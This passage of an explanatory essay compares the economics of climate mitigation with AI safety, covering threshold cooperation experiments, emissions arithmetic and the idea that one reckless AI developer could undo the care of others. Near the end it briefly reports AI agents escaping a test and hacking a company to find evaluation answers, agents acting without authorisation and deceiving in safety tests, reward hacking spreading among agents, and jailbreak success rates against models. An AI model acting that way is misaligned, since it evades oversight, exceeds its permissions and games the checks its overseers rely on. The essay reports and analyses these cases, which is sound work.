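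With a widely uncertain threshold, the results were the reverse of what theory predicts for self-interested players. In theory, cooperation should collapse under the sum rule but can survive under the minimum rule. Under the sum rule, one more token raises the chance of success by about one percentage point. That is worth about 15 cents to the player who gives it, and the token also pays them 5 cents, but each token after the tenth costs them 50 cents. Self-interested players should therefore give little. Under the minimum rule, if everyone gives one more token, the chance of success rises by about nine percentage points, which is worth about €1.36 to each player. Each player therefore does best by giving 20 tokens if the others do.

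Under the minimum rule, a few players caused the collapse. Average contributions hardly differed from those with a known threshold, but 17 per cent of players now gave fewer than 15 tokens and 5 per cent gave nothing. In 40 per cent of the groups, at least one member gave fewer than ten tokens, so those groups were certain to fail however much the others gave.

Part of the fall from 90 to 15 per cent would have happened even if everyone had given exactly 15 tokens. Such a group is sure to succeed if the threshold is 15, but has only a 55 per cent chance if the threshold could be anything from 10 to 20. The rest of the fall, from 55 to 15 per cent, came from groups whose lowest contribution was below 15.

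There was no such further loss under the sum rule. A group that gives 150 tokens in total has about a 50 per cent chance of reaching a threshold between 100 and 200, and the groups also averaged 50 per cent. Almost a third of players gave fewer than 15 tokens, a larger share than under the minimum rule, but the quarter who gave all 20 made up for them.

### Pledges

The Vienna students had already played once without pledges and had not learned the result. The experimenters then put them into new groups, where each student proposed a group total and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges before choosing how much to contribute.

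| Rule and threshold | Chance of success without pledges | Chance of success with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, known | 30% | 90% |
| Minimum, widely uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, known | 30% | 60% |
| Sum, widely uncertain | 37% | 50% |

The largest gain came under the minimum rule with a known threshold. Every player who had given fewer than 15 tokens the first time now pledged to give more, and 77 per cent of players gave exactly what they pledged. Keeping a pledge under this rule is in a player's own interest, because anyone who gives fewer than 15 tokens is certain to lose €15. Under the sum rule, a player can hope that others will give more than they need to, and only 52 per cent gave exactly what they pledged.

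Pledges helped less when the threshold was highly uncertain. Under the minimum rule, the most common pledge was 20 tokens, which would have removed all risk if everyone had made and kept it. Only 35 per cent of players pledged that much. About half gave exactly what they had pledged.

The researchers doubt that practice contributed to the improvement, although the round with pledges always came second. The students had learned nothing about how others behaved in the first round, and in most public goods experiments contributions fall as players gain experience.

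### Does uncertainty also hurt under the sum?

The Vienna design followed two earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012, 2014) on how uncertainty about climate tipping points affects cooperation. They used almost the same game, but only with the sum rule, and got very different results. With a known threshold, 80 per cent of their groups succeeded. With a widely uncertain threshold, the chance of success was 7 per cent, and even with the narrow range of 140 to 160 it was zero.

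Barrett and Dannenberg's players pledged about as much as the Vienna students did, but when the threshold was uncertain they gave only about half of what they had pledged. The Vienna researchers suggest that practice may explain the shortfall. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had five practice rounds in changing groups and may have learned from them how far others fell short of their pledges, while the Vienna students had no such experience to make them suspicious. The Vienna researchers do not consider the question settled, because the experiments may also have differed in other small ways.

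If their explanation is right, the good results under the sum rule in Vienna apply mainly to people who have not yet seen others break their promises. Governments have watched one another make and miss climate targets for decades, so in this respect they are more like Barrett and Dannenberg's players.

*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) also found that uncertainty about the threshold is harmful when contributions are added together. Each group had six members, who started with €40 each and could contribute up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. When players knew that the threshold was €120, every group reached it.

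In a second version, the threshold could be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240, all equally likely. In a third, the players did not know the odds either. A student in another room had set the odds by distributing 52 balls among the possible thresholds, without knowing what the balls were for. Contributions became more erratic in both versions, and cooperation fell most when the odds were unknown. Groups did better if their members made early and credible commitments.

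Some of this decline would occur even in a group that cooperated perfectly. When all the thresholds are equally likely, the best total for the group is €100, which gives it only a 46 per cent chance of success. Contributing more would cost more than the extra safety is worth. Self-interested players would stop at €40 or less.

The experiments suggest that uncertainty usually weakens cooperation under the sum rule, and that how much depends heavily on whether people keep their promises. Under the minimum rule, uncertainty severely damaged cooperation in Vienna even though average contributions were close to what players had pledged. This is worrying for AI safety if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much precaution is enough to prevent one, and unlike the Vienna students, developers can't even agree on a range.

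### From students to states and firms

Devetag and Ortmann complain that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their results hold outside the laboratory. They expect failures to be rare in the real world, because many of the changes that help laboratory groups, such as letting players communicate and observe one another, also make the games more like real life. Their argument is good when parties meet often and can check what the others are doing. It is weaker for problems like the one in Vienna, where players could communicate but most groups still failed under the minimum rule once the threshold was highly uncertain.

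Small stakes may make people careless, and a student who contributes nothing risks only €15. A government that neglects a serious danger risks the lives of its citizens. Governments and companies also have advisers, and they can sign contracts and inspect one another's work. These differences should make them more reliable than the students. But van Huyck's players could try again after a bad round, and the survivors of an AI catastrophe might not get another chance.

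The players in these games also had identical costs and losses. Real parties differ, and as the example of country D showed, a party with little to lose may choose a low level of protection even when it fully trusts the others. Players also could not get ahead of the others by contributing less, so the experiments left out a motive for AI developers, who may gain a lead over their rivals by skipping precautions.

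The exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to what states and firms will do. The comparison between the rules is more useful, because the Vienna researchers drew students from the same pool and gave them the same costs and losses under both. Larger groups are also likely to find cooperation harder outside the laboratory, though it may break down at a different group size. If only a handful of frontier developers matter, their number falls between the pairs that usually succeeded and the groups of six that almost always failed, so the experiments don't support a clear forecast for them.

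## Why climate mitigation depends on total emissions cuts

Economists class climate mitigation as an aggregate-effort good because a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO₂) has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Winds mix CO₂ through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it stays there for centuries.

Many other pollutants behave differently. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, uses one formula for both kinds. The pollution that country *i* suffers is

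*Gᵢ* = *φᵢgᵢ* + the sum of *εᵢⱼgⱼ* over all other countries *j*

where *g* is what each country emits, *φᵢ* is the weight of country *i*'s own emissions at home, and *εᵢⱼ* is the weight of country *j*'s emissions in country *i*. For acid rain, *εᵢⱼ* is large if the two countries are close and the wind tends to blow from *j* to *i*. For CO₂, all the weights are equal, so every country faces the same plain sum.

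### How much warming a tonne causes

Warming is roughly proportional to all the CO₂ people have ever emitted, partly by coincidence. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller fraction of each new tonne as total emissions grow, so more of it stays in the air. These two effects roughly cancel. The timing of emissions also matters little. If emissions stopped, the oceans would keep absorbing CO₂, which cools the surface, but they would also absorb less and less heat, which warms it, so the temperature would stay about the same.

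The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a central estimate in 2021 of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with its climate goals every year. In its 2026 summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, it puts five years of emissions at the current rate at about 200 billion tonnes of CO₂, or 40 billion a year. A country with 1 per cent of the total therefore emits 0.4 billion tonnes a year, which causes warming of

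0.4 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C = 0.00018°C

or between about 0.0001 and 0.00025°C across the IPCC's range. Türkiye is about this size, with 1.1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions according to Argus Media. If it stopped emitting for a year, nobody could measure the effect on the world's temperature. The whole world's emissions add about 0.018°C a year by the same calculation. Five years add 0.09°C, close to UNEP's own figure of about 0.1°C.

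The European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) attributes 73.8 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, excluding land use, to CO₂ from fossil fuels and 17.6 per cent to methane. Methane breaks down in roughly a decade, so the warming it causes depends more on the current rate of emissions than on the total since industrialisation. Mitigation as a whole is therefore a weighted sum of cuts in different gases. A tonne of methane counts for far more than a tonne of CO₂, but a tonne of either gas counts the same wherever it is emitted.

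### How far the largest emitters can get alone

In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 54.1 billion tonnes of CO₂, according to the Commission. China, the United States, India, the European Union, Russia and Indonesia together produced 62 per cent of this. *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026) puts China's share at 29.5 per cent, the US's at 11.1 per cent and India's at 8.3 per cent. The EU's was 5.8 per cent. Only sixteen emitters produced more than 1 per cent each, according to Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026). Many countries emit very little. Albania, for example, emitted 7.7 million tonnes in the whole year, less than the 9.6 million tonne rise in China's emissions, which the Commission describes as broadly stable.

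How much these few could achieve without the rest depends on the target. UNEP sets out two pathways. The easier one requires the world to cut emissions by 24 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and has a 66 per cent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C. The harder one requires cuts of 45 per cent by 2035 and 69 per cent by 2040, and has a 66 per cent chance of keeping the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100.

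The table shows how much different groups would have to cut emissions if every other country's stayed at their 2025 level. The last column compares the group's costs with those of a world in which every country makes the same percentage cut. It assumes a country's costs rise in proportion to its size and to the square of its percentage cut, so the last tonnes cost more to cut than the first. The results are approximate, partly because the sources count emissions slightly differently.

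| Who cuts | Share of emissions | Easier pathway, 2035 | Harder pathway, 2035 | Harder pathway, 2040 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 24% | 45% | 69% | 1.00 |
| Everyone but Türkiye | 99% | 24% | 46% | 70% | 1.01 |
| Everyone but the US | 89% | 27% | 51% | 78% | 1.12 |
| G20 countries | 76% | 32% | 59% | 91% | 1.32 |
| Everyone but China | 71% | 34% | 64% | 98% | 1.42 |
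| Six largest emitters | 62% | 39% | 73% | Impossible | 1.61 |
| China, US and India | 49% | 49% | 92% | Impossible | 2.04 |

Three governments could in principle keep the world on the easier pathway until 2035 by halving their emissions, at about twice the cost of a shared effort. Because total cuts determine the outcome, wide participation mainly saves money at first. It becomes indispensable only as the required cut approaches the willing countries' share of emissions. The total cost of reaching the target rises by only about 1 per cent if Türkiye stays out, but by about 42 per cent if China does. The other countries' costs rise by more, about 2 per cent without Türkiye and 100 per cent without China, because they also take over the missing country's share.

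The table overstates what small groups can achieve, because emissions elsewhere are unlikely to stay constant. UNEP reports that over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. In the first half of 2026, emissions fell slightly in China and the US, but increases in India and Brazil offset those declines, according to Climate TRACE (2026), a group that tracks emissions from individual sources.

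A cut still does some good when increases elsewhere outweigh it. The EU's annual emissions fell by 36 per cent, or about 1.7 billion tonnes, between 1990 and 2025, while the world's rose by 22 billion tonnes. If the EU's emissions had stayed at their 1990 level, the world's total would now be about 3 per cent higher.

### The Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and almost every country joined. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each member chooses its own target, known as a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. Members have to report on their progress but don't have to reach their targets, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. A member can leave by giving a year's notice.

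An earlier treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, set binding targets only for rich countries. The US never ratified it, and Canada gave notice in 2011 that it would leave. LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required?*, a textbook chapter, classes many of the Paris initiatives as easy coordination, in which governments promise what already suits them. The hope is that small steps build confidence for more costly ones. The chapter's example is the joint announcement by the US and China in November 2014, which showed other countries that the two biggest emitters had begun to act and encouraged them to make their own pledges.

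The outlook has improved since then. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports that projections of warming this century stood at 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. UNEP now expects 2.8°C under current policies. Emissions growth slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year in the decade after.

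It is hard to tell how much of this the agreement caused. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but also notes that solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Governments would have built some of those solar farms without any treaty. Collective action has also essentially stalled for five years, according to the *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) from Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' targets and policies. The update projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies.

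The pledges are modest. If countries fully carried out all the new ones, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, about half of what the easier pathway requires and at most a third of what the harder one requires. The six largest emitters could achieve the same reduction alone by cutting their own emissions by 18 to 24 per cent. Near-universal membership has created a common system of targets and reports, but under the sum rule, small cuts by every country count no more than larger cuts by a few that add up to the same total.

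### What the American exit cost

The US has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back early the next year. The second, under President Trump, took effect in January 2026.

When Climate Action Tracker removed the American targets for 2035 and for net zero emissions from its projections, projected warming by 2100 rose by 0.06 to 0.07°C. Anne Olhoff, lead author of UNEP's report, puts the effect of the change in US policy at about 0.1°C, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). UNEP uses Climate Action Tracker's data, so the two figures are not independent, and rounding could account for most of the difference between them.

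By the IPCC's central estimate, 0.065°C corresponds to about 145 billion tonnes of CO₂. The US emits greenhouse gases equivalent to about 6 billion tonnes a year, so the loss amounts to roughly 24 years of its emissions at today's rate. That is large for a single country but small compared with the remaining problem, since UNEP expects about 2.6°C of warming even if countries carry out their submitted plans.

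The estimate compares a world in which the US meets its former targets with one in which it has none, rather than measuring actual emissions. The US might well have missed those targets even if it had stayed in the agreement. US emissions rose by 131.5 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country and more than the combined emissions of Angola, Afghanistan, Armenia and Albania, then fell slightly in the first half of 2026. UNEP expected in 2025 that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the American reversals over the next few years, as Tandon and Keating (2025) reported in *UNEP*.

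The calculation also leaves out any influence on other governments. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that American diplomacy is pressing other countries to pull back too. Climate Action Tracker lists the US, Canada and New Zealand as countries that are rolling back their climate policies, though it does not blame the US for the other two rollbacks. If the exit did persuade other large emitters to do less, it would add more than 0.07°C of warming.

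US emissions still count toward the global total even though the country left the treaty. In November 2025, the US government asked UNEP to remove American data from that year's report, and UNEP's head called this impossible, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Other countries' efforts also still count, whereas under the minimum rule the US exit would have cancelled them.

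### Net zero and tipping points

Warming follows the running total of CO₂ emissions, so it stops only when that total stops growing. This requires net zero emissions, where people remove as much CO₂ from the air as they add. UNEP's harder pathway reaches net zero around 2050. A group of large emitters can't get the world to net zero while other countries keep emitting, unless the group also removes the others' CO₂. Almost every country therefore has to take part eventually, as with a weakest-link good.

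If every country but one reached zero emissions and the last kept emitting CO₂ for another hundred years, the consequences would still depend on the total emitted by all countries.

| The holdout's emissions each year | Share of today's total | Extra warming after a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion tonnes | 1% | 0.018°C |
| 4 billion tonnes | 10% | 0.18°C |
| 12 billion tonnes | 30% | 0.54°C |

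The world could tolerate a small country's refusal to cut emissions for a very long time. It could not ignore a holdout the size of China, but other countries would still keep nearly all the benefit of their own cuts. They could also make up for the holdout's emissions by removing CO₂, whereas under a strict minimum rule no extra effort by others could compensate. How much they could remove is uncertain. The harder pathway already relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, and UNEP doubts that the technology can grow that fast.

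Tipping points raise a different difficulty, because damage does not rise smoothly with emissions if an irreversible change begins at a particular temperature. UNEP warns that each fraction of a degree adds to the risk of such changes in ice sheets, ocean circulation, coral and the carbon locked in frozen ground. Cuts slightly too small to keep the world below the threshold may achieve little, so the last few cuts needed to stay below it are very valuable.

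Whether the threshold is crossed still depends on everyone's total emissions, however, and nobody knows where it is. Suppose an ice sheet will begin to collapse somewhere in the next half a degree of warming, with every point equally likely. One year's emissions from a country with 1 per cent of the total then raise the chance of collapse by 0.00018 degrees ÷ 0.5 degrees, or about 1 in 2,800. A country that emits ten times as much raises it ten times as much. Because the threshold is uncertain, the risk rises gradually with emissions, and the temptation to free-ride returns. Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory groups faced the same change in incentives when their threshold was uncertain.

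### Leakage

One country's emissions cuts may be partly offset by increases elsewhere, which economists call leakage. When a group of countries burns less oil, the price falls and others burn more. If the group taxes carbon, some steelworks may move abroad. Leakage can also occur, according to Harstad, if damage accelerates as the planet warms, because one country's cuts then make the next tonne less harmful and give other countries less reason to limit their emissions.

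In Harstad's model, the strength of this last effect depends on how quickly the harm from an extra tonne rises as total emissions grow, and how quickly the benefit of burning an extra tonne falls as a country burns more. If the harm from each tonne is constant, there is no leakage. If the harm rises as quickly as the benefit falls, a second country responding to the first cancels half of the first country's cut. If the benefit of each extra tonne never falls, leakage is 100 per cent.

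In that last case, cuts by a few countries would achieve nothing unless the others also agreed to limit their emissions, and climate mitigation would resemble a weakest-link good. The assumption is hard to believe, since countries use fossil fuels first where they are most useful. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled the results of economic models and found an average leakage rate of about 14 per cent for climate policies without a charge on imports. At that rate, a cut of 100 tonnes lowers the world's emissions by 86. The six largest emitters would need to cut 45 per cent, rather than 39 per cent, to keep to the easier pathway in 2035. Leakage therefore makes it more expensive to act without the rest, but each country's cuts still lower total emissions. Charges on imports can reduce leakage.

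### Geoengineering and cheap technology

The sum rule applies to CO₂ in the air, but not necessarily to temperature. Solar geoengineering could also lower temperature, for example by using aircraft to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. Smith and Wagner (2018) estimated that such a programme would cost little more than $2 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. Barrett lists geoengineering under single best effort for this reason.

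Everyone wants an asteroid stopped, but governments may disagree about how much solar geoengineering should cool the planet and about what the particles will do to rainfall. The state that wants the most cooling can impose it on all the others, so there may be too much cooling. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem. Unlike an emissions treaty, which has to push reluctant states to act, a treaty on geoengineering would have to restrain the keenest state.

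Geoengineering would also leave the CO₂ in the atmosphere, so the oceans would keep acidifying. If the spraying ever stopped, the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two. Geoengineering can replace some of the benefits of mitigation, but only while someone keeps it going.

Clean technology also has a best-shot element, since Barrett classifies knowledge as a best-shot good. Once a few countries have made solar panels cheap, every other country can cut emissions at lower cost. Cheaper panels may do more for the climate than the inventing countries' own emissions cuts, and developing them requires no worldwide agreement. But each country still has to install the panels, and the resulting cuts add to the total like any others.

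### Does free riding explain climate policy?

Emissions add up as a matter of physics, but not everyone accepts the usual political explanation for why governments do too little, which is that they are free riding. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the evidence for this explanation is weak. If governments feared free riders, they should hold back when others do nothing and do more when a treaty binds others. They find that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing, and whether or not a treaty dealt with free riding.

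They think conflict within countries explains more than free-riding does. A carbon tax hurts coal companies and their workers but helps firms that build wind turbines, and policy depends on which side has more power. American history fits this view well. The United States had much the same incentive to free-ride in 2020, 2021 and 2026, but it left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and left again as the presidency changed hands.

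Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that the theory of free riding doesn't predict what Aklin and Mildenberger went looking for. Harstad's basic model shows why. Each of *n* countries chooses an effort *xᵢ*, and its well-being is

*uᵢ* = *aX* − (*kᵢ* + *xᵢ*)² ÷ 2

where *X* is the sum of all efforts, *a* is what a unit of effort is worth to each country, and *kᵢ* reflects how costly it is for country *i* to contribute. The country does best for itself by choosing *xᵢ* = *a* − *kᵢ*. Other countries' efforts do not appear in this expression, so a free rider in this model takes no notice of what they do. The countries together would do best if each chose *na* − *kᵢ*, because that counts the benefit to all *n* of them.

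This seems right. A government that ignores its neighbours may still be free riding. But the evidence does count against the more hopeful idea that governments keep their climate promises because others would otherwise stop keeping theirs. If governments don't respond to one another, that threat isn't credible. On the other hand, the exit of a large member should then be less likely to prompt others to leave.

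The two explanations can both be true, since they concern different parts of the formula. Harstad notes that *k* can describe whoever has the power to approve a policy, so it can change with an election. In a group of ten countries with *a* = 1, a government that values cleaner air at home might have a *k* of −1 and choose an effort of 2. Its successor, with closer ties to the oil industry, might have a *k* of 0.5 and choose an effort of 0.5, a cut of three quarters. In this example, domestic politics explains the difference between the two governments, while free riding explains why both fall far short of the best efforts for the group, which would have been 11 and 9.5.

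Under President Obama, US federal agencies counted the harm a tonne of CO₂ does worldwide when they assessed new rules. The first Trump administration told them to concentrate on harm within the US, and the official cost of a tonne fell to roughly a seventh of its previous value. In theory, a free rider counts only domestic harm, but the agencies adopted this approach only after an election brought in a new administration.

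If domestic conflict matters as much as Aklin and Mildenberger believe, threats from abroad may achieve less than a treaty that strengthens supporters of climate policy at home. Harstad points out that a government may sign a treaty partly to constrain its successors. The Paris Agreement constrains them very little, since a new president can withdraw the US with a year's notice.

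## How one reckless developer could undo the care of the rest

If one country refuses to cut its emissions, the others still keep nearly all the benefit of their own cuts. A common argument in AI safety is that a careless developer would do much more damage, because its system could cause a catastrophe however careful everyone else had been. The argument has three premises:

1. A single AI system could do worldwide harm.
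2. Nobody else could stop or contain it in time.
3. Precautions by some developers do not make another developer's system safe.

Blomquist and colleagues make the case briefly by comparing AI with infectious disease. Unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, just as an outbreak in one country can spread to the rest. They suggest prioritizing basic safety measures and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case in much more detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but he writes about technology in general and names AI as only one possible source of danger.

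### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

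Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems that touch on vital national security. The motives of people and states also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

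He distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Actors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that people with extreme motives carry it out | One to several hundred |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | One or a few |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Many actors each do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | A great many |
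| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology that seemed worth using has a hidden and disastrous risk | One |

Climate change resembles a milder form of Type 2b. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards, and Bostrom thinks the world can tolerate a few who escape punishment. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, he thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to control what people do on its territory.

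A reckless AI developer could fit several of the types. If it released a model that could guide an amateur through making such a pathogen, it would create a Type 1 vulnerability. If it knowingly risked losing control of a system to stay ahead of a rival, that would be Type 2a. Bostrom describes a similar case in which the scientists of the Manhattan Project calculate a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere, and go ahead because they fear Germany will get the bomb first.

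He also doubts that one actor's caution helps much. It may do little against Type 2a and would do almost nothing against Type 1, since somebody else can still cause the harm. It could prevent a Type 0 accident, but only if less cautious actors didn't then rush to use the same technology.

### Could one system harm the whole world?

No AI system has caused anything close to devastation on Bostrom's scale, so the support for this premise comes from scenarios and much smaller failures. In one of his scenarios, five semi-skilled people could make a deadly biological agent in a year, and releasing it once would kill billions. If this were possible, he thinks somebody would probably destroy civilization within a few years. An AI system might make it possible by supplying the expertise such a group lacks.

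Two failures, both far short of worldwide harm, show that an AI system can harm people who have nothing to do with its developer. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

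AI might also make moderate harm easy without making worldwide harm possible. With Bostrom's "easy nukes", one person could destroy a city, but civilization would collapse only if hundreds of people did the same. If AI has this effect, total damage will depend on the number of incidents, and the reckless developer will matter to the extent that its system makes them more common. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way at all.

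### Could others stop it in time?

Bostrom warns that the world might have only hours or days to respond once a vulnerability became clear, while international agreements can take decades. Outsiders may also fail to see the danger coming. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) points out that a rival developer's poor safety culture is largely invisible, whereas everyone can see a fishery collapse.

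On the other hand, Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when protective technology makes the damage tolerable. Vaccines might do this for a pathogen, and software patches for a cyberattack. Even imperfect protection helps. If a developer has a 20 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe and others can stop nine out of ten, the remaining risk is 2 per cent.

This premise is therefore too strong. If there is any real chance of containing a failure, other parties can make up for the reckless developer's lack of care, which the minimum rule does not allow. If containment works well enough, safety may depend more on the best defence than on the weakest precaution.

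### Can careful developers make others safer?

A company's tests and safeguards apply only to its own systems, but its knowledge can spread. Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in robustness and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) to influence practice across the field, even if their inventors keep them private for a while. But a reckless developer still has to choose to use these advances, and they may help it build more powerful systems, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox".

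Bad behaviour can also spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents built from six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks in teams, and some cheated to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Rejecting cheats offered little protection, since 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The effect also carried over to new problems, on which 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record.

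These agents shared a record of each other's work, which rival companies' systems usually don't. But if agents from different developers increasingly work together, one badly trained system could make the others less safe. The reckless developer would then add to the world's risk through other developers' systems as well as its own.

### The arithmetic of independent risks

Suppose developer *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of causing a catastrophe, and that each developer's failures are independent of the others'. The world avoids a catastrophe only if every developer does, so

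chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If four careful developers each have a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 77 per cent, which leaves a total risk of about 23 per cent. If the careful developers made their own systems perfectly safe, the total would still be 20 per cent. If the reckless one cut its risk to 1 per cent instead, the total would fall to about 5 per cent.

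The total risk is nearly the sum of the five developers' risks, even though safety here looks like a weakest-link good. The five risks add up to 24 per cent, and the true total is less than one percentage point lower, because the sum double-counts cases in which two developers fail. Cutting one developer's risk by a percentage point also lowers the total by a similar amount, whichever developer it is. If the reckless developer goes from 20 to 19 per cent, the total falls by 0.96 points. If a careful one goes from 1 per cent to zero, it falls by 0.78 points. Under a strict minimum rule, the careful developer's improvement wouldn't lower the total at all.

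The careful developers can achieve little because they have only four points of risk left to remove, just as Albania can't cut more than it emits. The reckless developer accounts for 20 of the 24 points, or 83 per cent, while China accounts for about 30 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. In this example, AI differs from climate mainly in how much of the problem one party causes.

The table compares the true total with the plain sum and with the largest single risk, which would be the total under the minimum rule.

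| Risks of the five developers | Sum | True total if independent | Largest single risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1%, one at 20% | 24% | 23.2% | 20% |
| Four at 0%, one at 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Four at 0.1%, one at 2% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2% |
| Five at 1% | 5% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Five at 20% | 100% | 67.2% | 20% |

When all five developers have a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is almost five times the largest single risk. The number of developers then matters as much as how careful the worst one is. Small risks also add up over time. Five developers with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year each would together have about a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 20 years.

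Independent risks of any size can be converted into hazards, which follow the sum rule exactly, as tonnes of CO₂ do. A developer with risk *pᵢ* has a hazard of *hᵢ* = −ln(1 − *pᵢ*), which is about 0.01 for a risk of 1 per cent and 0.22 for a risk of 20 per cent. The developers' hazards add up to a total *H*, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*H*).

Large risks do bring back one feature of a weakest-link good: a developer's precautions are worth much more if it can trust the others to be careful too. Reducing one developer's risk by a percentage point helps only if none of the others causes a catastrophe anyway. If four others each have a 1 per cent risk of causing one, there is a 96 per cent chance that none will, so the developer's care is nearly always useful. If they each have a 50 per cent risk, that chance falls to 6 per cent, and the developer's care would rarely make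 a difference.

Suppose we compare developers' efforts instead of their risks, and each extra unit of precaution halves a developer's own risk. A unit from the reckless developer lowers the total risk by 9.6 points, about 25 times the 0.4 points from a careful one. This is the pattern of a weaker-link good, and climate mitigation shares it to some extent, since a country that has done little often still has cheap cuts to make.

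Careful developers may therefore do more good by helping the reckless one than by improving their own systems. If they could share a technique that halved the reckless developer's risk, the total risk would fall to 13.5 per cent, whereas making their own systems perfect would reduce it only to 20 per cent.

### When the weakest system decides everything

An attacker who looks for the least protected system can make safety depend on that system alone, which turns the near-sum into a true minimum. Suppose the five percentages are the chances that each developer's system will give a terrorist usable help with a biological weapon, and that the terrorist can make only one attempt. A terrorist who picks a system at random has a 4.8 per cent chance of getting that help, compared with 20 per cent for one who picks the weakest system. The 20 per cent figure would stay the same even if the other four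 systems were perfect.

Attackers can try more than once, which makes the weakest system an even more attractive target. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. Attempts succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time against the easiest model to break and 0.3 per cent of the time against the hardest. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 70 per cent chance of breaking the easiest model and a 3 per cent chance of breaking the hardest.

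Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which companies move their work to places with lighter rules. If the riskiest projects all moved to the laxest country, strict rules elsewhere would do little to restrain them.

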